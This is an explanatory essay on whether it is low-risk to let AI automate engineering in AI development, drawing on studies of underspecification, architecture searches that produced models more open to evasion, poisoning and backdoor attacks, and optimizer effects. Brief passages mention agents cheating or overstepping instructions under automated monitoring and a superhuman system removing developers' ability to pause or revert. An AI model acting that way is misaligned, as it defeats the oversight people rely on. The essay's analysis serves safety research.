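# Is it low-risk to let AI automate engineering, hyperparameter search and architecture changes?

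## The work being handed to AI and the case for calling it low-risk

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work that makes AI models more capable. Until about 2025, people did nearly all of it. AI systems now write most of the new code at Anthropic, a leading developer, and take part in most of its research. OpenAI is pursuing the same kind of automation. Much of the work handed to AI is engineering: writing and fixing the programs that train a model, making them run faster, and trying out different settings and changes to the model's internal design. A common assumption is that this work is safe to delegate as long as people control the model's goals, the data it learns from and the behaviour that training rewards. Whether that is true depends on how much the engineering of a model affects what it learns.

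### How developers build a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To build one, developers gather and filter text and choose an architecture, the arrangement of layers and operations that computes the model's output. They then run a training program that feeds the model text and measures how badly it predicted each next word (the loss). An optimizer, the rule for updating the weights, uses the loss to change them slightly. After very many of these steps, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not yet behave like an assistant, so developers train it further on examples of the behavior they want. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program called reward code scores them, and the optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely.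 Finally, engineers test the model, often compress it, and write the software that serves it to users.

Teams have to choose some settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. These include the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, and the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each change. Nobody can calculate the best values in advance, so teams train small models with different values and compare their loss on text held back from training. They test architectures the same way. Other engineers speed up the kernels, the short programs that carry out the arithmetic on the chips, to save money on every training step.

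*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It divides AI R&D between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains, build simulated training environments, and collect and generate datasets. The report also ranks the tasks by roughly increasing difficulty for AI, starting with software and hardware engineering, followed by running experiments, then ideas, and finally strategy and leadership.

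### How much of it AI does

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 percent, according to the newsletter kenhuangus, which relays Anthropic's numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, with Claude writing much of it and the engineer directing and reviewing. Anthropic cautions that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

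The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of who decides what to build. Anthropic tried to measure that too in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The company rated its R&D tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to AI working with no person in the loop. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at the level Anthropic labels "collaborates", AI does large pieces of the work under close human direction, and at the next level, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent of the work was at "collaborates" or above. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any measured area.

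In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had developed an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says the system works under human direction and that "people still set our research priorities".

All these figures are self-reported. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides a partial outside check on Anthropic's in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it examined internal data and interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up (quoted in the blog thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating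 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Staff told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assistance and less from fully autonomous work. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning. One finding, as summarised by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If so, AI mostly does the well-specified work in the middle and lower part of the ladder, which is the work the low-risk assumption covers.

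### The argument that engineering is low-risk

The argument that this work is low-risk starts from measurement. Changing a learning rate or rewriting a kernel produces a measurable result, such as a loss, a speed or a benchmark score, so a bad change shows up as a worse number and is discarded. Even Lermen (2026), a critic of automated research, writes in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that capabilities work has clean metrics and that a model cannot fake high performance on them. He contrasts this with properties such as honesty, which are hard even to define.

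Engineering changes are also easy to undo. Developers keep the old code and weights, so if they find a fault they can go back to the last good version. Lermen again agrees about the present, saying that developers today expect to be able to revert to an earlier model, retrain it or pause. He fears that a strongly superhuman system with bad aims could take those options away, but that scenario is very different from comparing twelve learning rates on a small model.

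Another argument for calling this work low-risk is that a model's values come from its training examples and reward code. A model learns to refuse a request for help with a weapon because the examples contain refusals and the reward code gives refusals a high score. A learning rate doesn't specify what to refuse. On this view, the people who write the examples and scoring rules determine what the model will and will not do, and the engineering affects only the speed and cost of training.

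Finally, researchers have always worked by trial and error. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, recall that the field's large advances involved many wrong directions and dead ends. Researchers picked optimizers because they worked, often without a theory of why. An AI agent runs the same comparisons faster than graduate students did by hand. Using one also frees up safety researchers, since every hour they spend reviewing kernel code is an hour they can't spend working on the reward.

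People imply this argument more often than they set it out. Toner and colleagues describe one camp that regards AI in research as a "mundane extension of existing software tools", comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. That is a judgement about how much automation will matter, and those who hold it may not have had safety in mind. One of the workshop's models of the future comes closer to the argument. It is named after Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts hold it back. In this model, AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people still devise new research programmes; progress stays at a manageable pace and people stay closely involved. OpenAI's assurance about research priorities and Anthropic's picture of the engineer who directs and reviews make a similar distinction. None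 of these statements addresses whether a new optimizer could change a model's conduct.

Weston and Foerster, two researchers at Meta, reject any division between work for AI and work for people. They want people and AI to work jointly at every stage, including on architectures, training recipes, optimizations and configurations, and they list safety, correctness and interpretability as open problems for systems that modify their own architecture or code. Their main reason is to keep people able to steer, and they offer no experiment in which an engineering change went wrong.

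Engineering already overlaps with work on data and reward, which weakens the case for calling it low-risk. CSET's list of engineering tasks includes generating datasets, and one workshop participant from a leading company had used AI tools to produce around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments. Developers also use language models as judges, at massive scale, to filter training data, help with safety training and grade solutions. A developer who wanted to delegate the engineering but keep data and reward for people would have to take some work back from AI.

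A change can be undone only if somebody notices the fault. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents working without pause would produce about a trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, while a thousand full-time researchers could read about a hundred million words. He is generous in assuming continuous output, but people would still be unable to keep up if the gap were much smaller. Raj reports that at Anthropic an automatic monitor checks every action of about 30,000 agents before it takes effect and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. Such a monitor may well catch an agent that cheats or oversteps its instructions during an experiment, which is a separate danger, but it has no misconduct to flag when an agent honestly tests a new learning rate.

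The case for low risk, however, depends mostly on the premise that data and reward determine what values a model learns. If they do, the rest of the engineering is harmless no matter how fast it goes. If they determine those values only in part, clean metrics and good archives help only to the extent that somebody measures the part that data and reward don't determine.

### Why the data do not settle what a model learns

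A vast number of different functions can fit any finite set of examples. The function a training run learns depends on everything else in the set-up, including the architecture, the optimizer, the learning rate, the order of the examples and the random initial weights. Every set-up has an inductive bias, whether deliberately chosen or not, which is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

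*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines the resulting problem precisely. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models whose average error on new examples from the training distribution is close to the lowest achievable. Developers ordinarily estimate this error by testing a model on examples from the same distribution that they held back from training. The models all score about the same on this test, but they may behave very differently on examples from another distribution.

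For example, suppose a filter has to sort requests to a chat assistant into harmful and harmless, and the test set holds 500 of each. The filter can use the content of a request or its tone, since most of the harmful requests in this set are hostile and most of the harmless ones are polite. Each clue points to the right answer 95 percent of the time in both groups. Model A has learned to judge by content and Model B by tone, so each gets 950 of the 1,000 requests right. If the clues err independently, the two models disagree on about 95 requests despite having the same score. A model that gives both clues equal weight also scores 95 percent, because it has to guess whenever they conflict.

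Then everyone starts to write politely. Model A still catches 475 of the 500 harmful requests. Model B labels all 1,000 requests harmless, so it misses every harmful one and its accuracy falls to 50 percent. Suppose training produced B instead of A because of a higher learning rate. Both runs used the same examples and labels, and both models scored 95 percent before the requests became polite. An engineer or AI agent comparing the runs would have called the change neutral, and would have adopted it if it also cut training time by a tenth. Real networks use a mix of many clues and seldom fail this cleanly.

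D'Amour and colleagues begin with an example that involves no neural network, the textbook model of an epidemic. In this model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so data from the first weeks determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a rate of 0.2 per day. Both pairs fit the early data, but the first implies that about 30 percent of the population will be ill at the peak and the second less than 5 percent. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started, and equally good fits predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

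### What happened when only the random seed changed

For full-size networks, they varied only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with the same code on the same ImageNet photographs. On the ordinary test the copies performed almost identically, with a mean accuracy of 75.9 percent and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to reveal what a model relies on. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the mean accuracy was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict how well it would do on the stress tests.

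Using a larger model reduced the variation only on some kinds of images. The group repeated the exercise with 30 copies of a larger and more accurate classifier. The copies started from one shared pre-trained model and differed in the seed and in how the researchers initialised the last stage of training. On pixelated images, their scores varied by 0.8 points, which was less than the ResNets' scores had. On images with reduced contrast, they varied by 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the ResNets, even though the standard deviation of their ordinary scores was again only about 0.1 points.

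A third experiment, on the early language model BERT, tested behavior closer to what developers of assistants worry about. The researchers pre-trained five copies, fine-tuned each of them 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are, and got scores between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. They then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to the sentence with "a man" or the one with "a woman", and did the same for many professions. The correlation between the models' answers and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 in some copies to 0.7 in others. The researchers had not changed the training data or the objective between runs, and the similarity scores did not reveal that some models relied much more on gender than others.

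A defender of the low-risk view can fairly reply that none of these systems is a modern assistant, that a random seed pushes a model in no particular direction, and that people have changed seeds for decades. The experiments show that models can behave differently despite similar scores on the ordinary test, but not that an engineer's changes make behaviour worse. However, a new seed is about the mildest change there is. It only scatters outcomes around the typical one, while a different optimizer or architecture can shift the typical outcome itself. An automated search that tries thousands of variants and keeps the best on one metric also has far more chances to select a model whose behaviour nobody has examined. Only experiments on the particular changes can show how large these effects are in practice. D'Amour and colleagues extend the warning to initialisation and to step-size schedules,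 which set how the learning rate changes during training and which engineers choose for convenience. Their results also suggest that training for the desired behaviour need not lower the ordinary score, so a developer who tests for it may be able to have both.

### Changes that preserve the function and changes that preserve the score

Underspecification is a problem only where a change can move a model from one member of F* to another. Some engineering is meant to be function-preserving, so the model should return the same output as before for every input. An example is a new kernel that computes the same product of two matrices in half the time. A score-preserving change meets a much weaker condition, because it keeps only the average error R the same, as the 50 ResNets did. The two are easy to confuse because a table of benchmark results shows "no difference" for both.

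| Work | What it alters | Meant to leave every output the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster kernel for the same arithmetic | Speed | Yes |
| Tidying or reorganising code | Ease of maintenance | Yes |
| Compressing a finished model | Memory and cost | No, only roughly the same |
| Fixing a bug in training or reward code | What the code computes | No |
| Hyperparameter search | The path that training takes | No |
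| New optimizer | The path that training takes | No |
| Architecture trial | The set of functions the model can learn | No |

An engineer can check the work in the first two rows directly, without any judgement about values, by running the old and new code on the same inputs and comparing the outputs one by one. The low-risk argument is strongest here, because the metric is the property that matters. But a change meant to preserve the outputs can still alter them. Chips round numbers, so a kernel that adds them in a different order can return slightly different last digits. This usually makes no visible difference in a single answer. During training, however, each step builds on the one before, so the differences can grow until the run ends with different weights, much as if someone had changed the random seed.

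The work in the lower rows is meant to change the model. A hyperparameter search, for example, can't find an improvement without changing some of the model's outputs.

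## Automated architecture search that also selected for vulnerability

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software was searching for better hyperparameters and architectures long before language models could write useful code. It tries many versions of a model and keeps those with the best score. Researchers have therefore had years to examine the selected models, including properties that the score didn't measure.

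### From tuning settings to inventing optimizers

In the early 2010s, most engineers tuned hyperparameters by hand or on a grid, training a model for every combination of a few values per setting. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that trying random combinations produces models that are as good or better in a small fraction of the computing time. Their analysis suggests that most hyperparameters do not matter much. Suppose only the learning rate matters and a second setting does nothing. Nine training runs on a three-by-three grid test only three learning rates, while nine random combinations test nine.

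Neural architecture search (NAS) extended the idea from settings to the design of the network. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one small network, the controller, to design others. The controller specifies an image classifier layer by layer, including the size and number of filters in each layer and which earlier layers feed into it. A program then builds and trains the classifier and measures its accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training. The controller is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on that accuracy. After 12,800 designs and some final tuning, the best classifier got 3.65 percent of the test images wrong on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its error rate was 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the best earlier model of a similar type, and it was slightly faster.

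Researchers have also automated the search for optimizers. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), by a team from Google and UCLA, treats an optimizer as a short program and searches the space of such programs. According to *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025), the search evolved candidates and tested them on proxy tasks, which stand in for real training jobs. It produced an optimizer called Lion. Adam, a widely used optimizer, sets the size of each weight's change using that weight's past gradients (the slopes of the loss, which give the direction to move the weight). Lion uses gradients only to choose a direction and moves every weight by the same amount, which saves memory. It cut the computing needed to train some image generators by a factor of up to 2.3 and did about as well as Adam or better on language models. Google adopted it for a model that predicts clicks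 on search ads. The team also found cases where the gain was small or not statistically significant, and *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that Lion's fixed-size steps can keep some models from settling on a solution.

### Why a search judges its candidates early

In each of these searches, the program repeatedly proposes a candidate, trains it for a while, scores it, and uses the score to decide what to keep and what to propose next. Training takes by far the most computation. Zoph and Le trained each candidate for 50 epochs, or passes over the training images, with 800 networks running at once. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the field, reports that the search used 800 GPUs, the chips used for training, for three to four weeks, which is equivalent to 46 to 61 years on a single GPU.

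Later methods reduced this computation mainly by training each candidate less. AmoebaNet, an evolutionary search, scores designs after a few epochs. ENAS lets candidates share weights, so none has to be trained from scratch. DARTS, one of the most popular methods, puts all the candidate operations into one large network and adjusts their mixture after a single training step instead of waiting for the weights to settle.

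An early score can rank designs in the wrong order. Suppose design A reaches 80 percent accuracy after an hour and peaks at 90, while design B reaches 70 percent after an hour and ends at 93. A search that scores both after an hour keeps A. The problem also affects recent searches for optimizers. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a search that scored candidates on 500-step runs. The winning optimizer reacts more strongly to the latest gradients than Adam does. The paper cautions that this trait may particularly suit short runs and needs checking on longer ones.

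Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, examined which designs early scoring had kept. The search methods they studied design a small block of operations, called a cell, and stack copies of it to make a network. The selected cells were unusually wide and shallow, with most of their operations taking the cell's input directly instead of working in sequence. When they randomly rewired the DARTS cell into deeper, narrower versions, training slowed as the depth grew. At ten times the usual learning rate, one of the deeper versions failed to learn at all. Keeping the wiring and randomising the operations made almost no difference, so the difference in speed came from the wiring. But the fast-learning cells were not necessarily more accurate than the others at the end of training.

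Shu and colleagues traced the speed to two quantities. The first, L, limits how abruptly the gradient can change as the weights move, so a small L means a smooth loss. The second, σ², is the variance of the gradient, or how much it differs from one batch of examples to the next. For stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest common optimizer, a known theorem limits how steep the loss can still be after N steps:

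E‖∇f(w)‖² ≤ 2(f(w₀) − f*)/H + (Lσ²/H) Σγₖ²

Here f(w₀) is the initial loss, f* is the lowest possible loss, γₖ is the learning rate at step k, and H is the sum of all N learning rates. Training has settled when the left side is near zero. A smooth loss and a low gradient variance both shrink the last term, so a network with these properties can settle sooner. A search that scores networks early in training will therefore tend to select for these properties, even though they are not part of the score.

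### Ten searches against seven hand-designed models

The same selection might also have made models easier to attack. To test this, Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, took designs from ten NAS methods, including DARTS, ENAS, AmoebaNet and one that samples designs at random, and compared them with seven human-designed classifiers, including ResNet, DenseNet and VGG. They trained all 17 with the same settings for 600 epochs on CIFAR-10, on its 100-class version CIFAR-100, and on a reduced, 60-class version of ImageNet.

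The searches did well on accuracy, which they were built to improve. On CIFAR-10, the searched models scored between 96.7 and 97.2 percent, and the hand-designed ones between 95.1 and 96.8. Pang and colleagues then tested the models against five kinds of attack, and the searched models were generally more vulnerable to all of them.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | Result for the searched models |
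|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The model mislabels an image after changes too small to notice | On CIFAR-10, over 90 percent success when the wrong label was the easiest one to reach and over 75 percent when it was the hardest |
| Poisoning | Wrong labels in the training data lower the model's accuracy | With 20 percent of CIFAR-100 labels randomised, accuracy fell about 4 points further than for hand-designed models |
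| Backdoor | A hidden pattern in an image forces a chosen answer | On CIFAR-10, nearly 100 percent success on most of them, at a cost of less than 3 points of ordinary accuracy |
| Copying | A replica learns to imitate the model from its answers | Replicas usually matched them more closely |
| Membership inference | The attacker learns whether an image was in the training data | On CIFAR-100, an average score more than 0.05 higher, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect |

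These differences vary a lot in size. The evasion gap was clear at small perturbations and shrank at larger ones, because every model eventually failed. The membership inference gap was small, and attacks on the hand-designed CIFAR-100 models were close to guessing. For copying, the gap depended on the replica's design. An ENAS replica had an average error of 1.13 to 1.15 when imitating two searched models and 1.38 to 1.46 when imitating two hand-designed ones. With a ResNet replica, the error was between 1.26 and 1.29 for all four.

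The searched models also tended to fail on the same images. Of 1,000 test images, more than 300 led to successful attacks on seven searched models, while fewer than ten did on seven hand-designed ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair because there were ten searched models but only seven hand-designed ones, so an image had to fool every hand-designed model to count. It still suggests that different search methods produced models with a shared weakness.

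### Why fast learners may be easier to attack

Pang and colleagues attribute the weakness to early scoring. An attacker looking for a harmful change to an image follows gradients, much as an optimizer does when looking for a helpful change to the weights. Both searches are easier when the loss is smooth, because a gradient measured at one point is still useful a short distance away, and when the gradient's variance is low, because a few samples are enough to estimate it. Pang and colleagues prove that, when each layer's weights are normalised, a loss that is smooth in the weights is also smooth in the input, which is what an attacker changes.

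Their measurements fit this account. The searched models they examined had flatter loss plots than hand-designed ones, and their gradient variance before training was more than a hundred times smaller. The account also applies to poisoning, because a network that fits its examples easily will fit wrong labels too.

These results are correlations, and the two groups of designs differ in many other ways. Pang and colleagues came closer to a causal test by making the cell in the DARTS design deeper and replacing its skip connections. Skip connections pass a signal onward unchanged and help gradients travel through the network. After the changes, the success rate of evasion with the hardest target label fell from 86.7 to 65.6 percent. Backdoor success fell from 99.9 to 84.2 percent, although the backdoor now lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by 4.6 points instead of 2.7. The membership score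 fell from 0.562 to 0.527. But poisoning did more damage to the altered designs than to the original.

The experiment shows that design affects vulnerability even when the training data stay the same. It does not establish that smoothness is the cause, because a deeper cell with different operations also differs in many other ways. Pang and colleagues call their account a possible explanation. They studied mainly one family of searches, which assemble networks from repeated cells, and did not settle whether robustness, accuracy and search efficiency conflict in principle.

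### What other studies found

*On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), a study from the same period, supports the idea that the search itself caused some of the vulnerability. It tested searched and hand-designed models that had received no special training against attacks. On CIFAR-10, a strong evasion attack reduced the hand-designed models to accuracies between 20 and 26 percent and the searched ones to between 3 and 11 percent. The researchers then assembled cells at random from the operations available to DARTS. These random designs averaged 14.5 percent accuracy under the attack, against 7.1 percent for the cell that DARTS had chosen, while their ordinary accuracy was only about 1.5 points lower. The comparison used only four random designs, which varied widely. Their average under attack was also below that of every hand-designed model, so the operations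 themselves may account for some of the vulnerability.

Other results from Devaguptapu and colleagues are too mixed to support a general verdict on automated search. Under a weaker attack on CIFAR-10, most of the searched models did better than all the hand-designed ones. On the full ImageNet, the hand-designed DenseNet-169 resisted the strong attack better than the standard searched models, but ResNet-18 and VGG16 did worse than all of them. The most robust model of all was a version of EfficientNet, which engineers had scaled up from a design found by search.

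The proposed mechanism is less certain than the vulnerability itself. *AdvRush* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2021) starts from evidence that networks are harder to fool when their loss is smoother in the input, which is nearly the opposite of what Pang and colleagues argue. Its search penalises sharp curvature of the loss in the input. Without training against attacks, the architecture it selected kept 55.9 percent accuracy under a simple attack, compared with 50.6 percent for DARTS and 50.7 percent for ResNet-18. The paper also found no clear link between robustness and the width or depth of a cell.

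Both groups may be partly right, because a smooth surface makes the best direction of attack easier to find but can also limit how much an attacker can achieve with a small step. They also measured different things. Pang and colleagues plotted the loss along random directions, whereas Mok and colleagues penalised curvature along a direction in which they expected it to be high. Until someone separates these effects, we can safely conclude only that several popular searches returned models that were more accurate but less robust under strong attacks on small images, which early scoring could plausibly explain.

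Training against attacks can also close the gap. After Mok and colleagues trained several designs on attacked images, DARTS was 46.8 percent accurate under a demanding set of attacks, compared with 43.2 percent for ResNet-18 and 47.5 percent for DenseNet-121. Pang and colleagues found this training less reliable, as some of their searched models caught up with the hand-designed ones but others were still behind in both accuracy and robustness.

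### When the search measures fairness

If a search fails to select for properties missing from its score, the obvious remedy is to add them. Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) did this for face recognition in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*. Face recognition systems often make more mistakes for some groups of people than for others. Developers commonly blame the training data and try to correct the data or the finished model. Dooley and colleagues instead asked how much of the bias comes from the architecture and hyperparameters.

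They first trained 29 existing architectures in 355 runs, varying the optimizer, learning rate and loss function. They used two collections of celebrity photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2, with men and women equally represented. The error is the share of photographs for which the model's closest match shows a different person. To measure fairness, they counted how many photographs of other people the model placed too close to each photograph, averaged this count for men and for women, and took the difference. They call this difference the rank disparity, and zero means equal treatment.

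Accuracy was a poor guide to fairness. Among models with an error below 30 percent, the correlation between error and disparity was 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. The most accurate models had low disparities on VGGFace2 but not on CelebA.

The researchers then searched 729 variants of a strong existing architecture, the Dual Path Network (DPN), along with the optimizer, learning rate and loss function, aiming to lower both error and disparity. To save compute, they trained candidates for as few as 25 epochs before choosing which to train for up to 100, so early scoring does not by itself prevent a search from finding fairer models.

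On VGGFace2, the resulting model had a disparity of 0.23 and an error of 3.66 percent, compared with 0.27 and 3.56 percent for the original DPN, so it was modestly fairer but slightly less accurate. The other existing models in that comparison were worse on both measures. On CelebA, the best searched model had an error of 3.22 percent and a disparity of 1.96, compared with 11.3 percent and 4.6 for ArcFace, an established method. The advantage in accuracy may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Dooley and colleagues elsewhere report an error of 4.35 percent for ArcFace on the same photographs.

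Although the search used only gender labels, its models were also fairer than existing ones across race and age on two other datasets, by all five fairness measures the researchers tried. When they trained a small classifier to guess a person's gender from the new design's internal features, it was right 68 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 86 to 95 percent for versions of the original DPN. The new design therefore seems to rely less on gender to tell people apart. Dooley and colleagues caution that they studied only a few datasets and that a fairer score does not make a face recognition system appropriate to use.

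Searches that target robustness have had similar successes. *A3D* (2022) found that a guided search scored on robustness produced more robust designs than random search, but used more compute. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) describes a search for both accuracy and robustness. The resulting designs stayed competitive with hand-designed ones as the tasks became harder.

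A search can thus worsen a property that it does not measure. Adding the property to the score can help, but does not guarantee an improvement. Dooley and colleagues tried two other search methods that aimed at both accuracy and fairness. The resulting models had disparities of 0.41 and 0.60, worse than the DPN that people had designed without any fairness goal. Mok and colleagues found a similar result when they included attacks in the score of a DARTS-style search. After identical training against attacks, the resulting designs kept 46 to 49 percent accuracy under a strong attack, while ordinary DARTS, which ignores robustness, kept 50.5 percent. Developers therefore have to test the chosen design for the property they wanted, even when the search included it.

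The face recognition study also suggests that controlling the data may not be enough. One common correction mislabels some training photographs from the group on which the model does better. Dooley and colleagues applied it to three designs that their search had found on CelebA. It cut the first design's disparity from 2.18 to 0.03 but raised its error from 3.25 to 5.2 percent. In the other two, it more than doubled the disparity and raised the error to over 12 percent.

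## How replacing Adam with Muon changes what a network learns

Replacing the optimizer can change which solution a neural network learns, because the loss has many low points and the optimizer's path affects which one it reaches. The swap still looks safer than an architecture search, since the layers, data and objective stay the same and the new optimizer only has to reach a low loss sooner. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) traces this emphasis on speed to convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a single bowl. Every sound optimizer ends up at the bottom of the bowl, so optimizers can differ only in how fast they get there.

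Pascanu and colleagues give small demonstrations that they liken to thought experiments. In one, they trained a network on three versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one after another, with the pixels shuffled differently each time. They tuned each optimizer separately and stopped training on each version according to its test error. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that takes some account of how weights affect one another, forgot less of the earlier versions than networks trained with SGD or AdamW, a common variant of Adam, even when they all started from the same weights. The Shampoo networks therefore had the best average score at the end.

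Pascanu and colleagues see this as an opportunity, since developers could choose an optimizer for the kind of solution it tends to produce. But a developer who chooses an optimizer only for speed also gets its other effects. Muon is a good test case because large developers have already switched to it, mainly for speed.

### How the optimizers update a layer

The weights of one layer form a matrix W. The gradient G is a matrix of the same shape, with one slope for each weight. Gradient descent (GD) moves every weight downhill in proportion to its slope:

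W ← W − ηG

Here η is the learning rate. SGD does the same with a gradient estimated from a small batch of examples. Engineers usually replace G with a running average of recent gradients, known as momentum, which smooths out the noise between batches.

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, M for the gradient and V for its square, and divides one by the root of the other:

W ← W − η M / (√V + ε)

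The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Because of the division, a weight whose gradient has steadily been 0.001 moves about as far as one whose gradient has steadily been 10. If the averages covered only the latest step, each weight would move up or down by η, depending on the sign of its gradient. Theorists often study this simplified version, called SignGD. AdamW also shrinks all the weights slightly at each step.

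Muon treats the matrix as a whole. Any matrix can be split by singular value decomposition (SVD) into a sum of patterns, each of which links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs with a certain strength. Muon decomposes the momentum-averaged gradient into USVᵀ, where U and V hold the patterns and S holds their strengths, the singular values. It then discards S:

W ← W − ηUVᵀ

Every pattern in the gradient therefore gets a step of the same size, however strong it was. An exact SVD at every step would be too slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication called Newton–Schulz iterations. Engineers use Muon for the weight matrices inside the network and usually train the remaining weights with Adam.

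*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two facts, that the capital of France is Paris and that the capital of Italy is Rome. Suppose a two-by-two matrix has to store both, and the French fact appears nine times as often in a batch. If each fact has its own coordinate, the gradient has entries of size 9 and 1 in opposite corners and 0 elsewhere. Gradient descent takes a step nine times as large towards the French fact as towards the Italian one, while SignGD and Muon take equal steps towards both.

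Now suppose the network represents France as (1, 1)/√2 and Italy as (1, −1)/√2, and does the same for their capitals. The facts and their frequencies have not changed, but the gradient now has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). All four entries have the same sign, so SignGD moves all four weights equally, which is a step towards the French fact alone, while Muon still moves equally towards both facts.

| Optimizer | Step towards the French and Italian facts, separate coordinates | The same, shared coordinates |
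|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 9 and 1 | 9 and 1 |
| SignGD (simplified Adam) | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Muon | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Later steps would correct much of SignGD's neglect of Italy, because the French part of the gradient shrinks as the network learns it. Still, the example shows that Adam's behaviour, unlike that of GD and Muon, depends on the coordinates in which a network happens to store information.

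### Why developers switched

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024, and it became popular through a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which Muon trained models nearly twice as fast as Adam across a wide range of sizes. Wang and colleagues trained a language model with 160 million weights for 10,000 steps with each optimizer, and its validation loss was 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Zhipu AI used Muon to pre-train GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4.

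Developers adopted Muon before anyone could explain its success. Its creators jokingly credited "divine benevolence", according to *To Use or Not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović and Ranganath, 2026), which looks for hidden downsides to Muon's faster training.

### Strong patterns first or all at once

Dragutinović and Ranganath start with a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has two layers, U and V, and computes VUx from an input x, without the nonlinear steps that real networks use. The relation between inputs and correct outputs in the data splits into patterns, each with a strength s. For each pattern, σ is how strongly the network has learned it so far. Training starts with σ near zero and ends when σ = s.

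Under GD, σ follows the equation

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

The factor σ appears because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weights. A pattern therefore grows slowly while both layers have small weights, and faster as it gets stronger. Early growth is exponential at a rate of 2s, so the time needed to learn a pattern is proportional to 1/s.

Muon can be studied through Spectral GD, a simplified version that has no momentum and computes the decomposition exactly. Its updates don't depend on the size of the gradient, so both layers grow at a constant speed. Their product grows as t² until it reaches s, which takes time proportional to √s.

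Take one pattern with s = 10 and another with s = 1. Under GD, the learning times are in the ratio 0.1 to 1, so the network learns the strong pattern about ten times sooner. If both start at σ = 0.001, the equation implies that the weak pattern has reached only 0.4 percent of its final strength by the time the strong one has reached 99 percent. Under Spectral GD, both patterns have reached σ = 1 at time 1. The weak pattern is then complete, while the strong one is only a tenth of the way and finishes at time √10, or about 3.2. (The units of time differ between the two methods, so the figures compare the order of learning and not the speed.)

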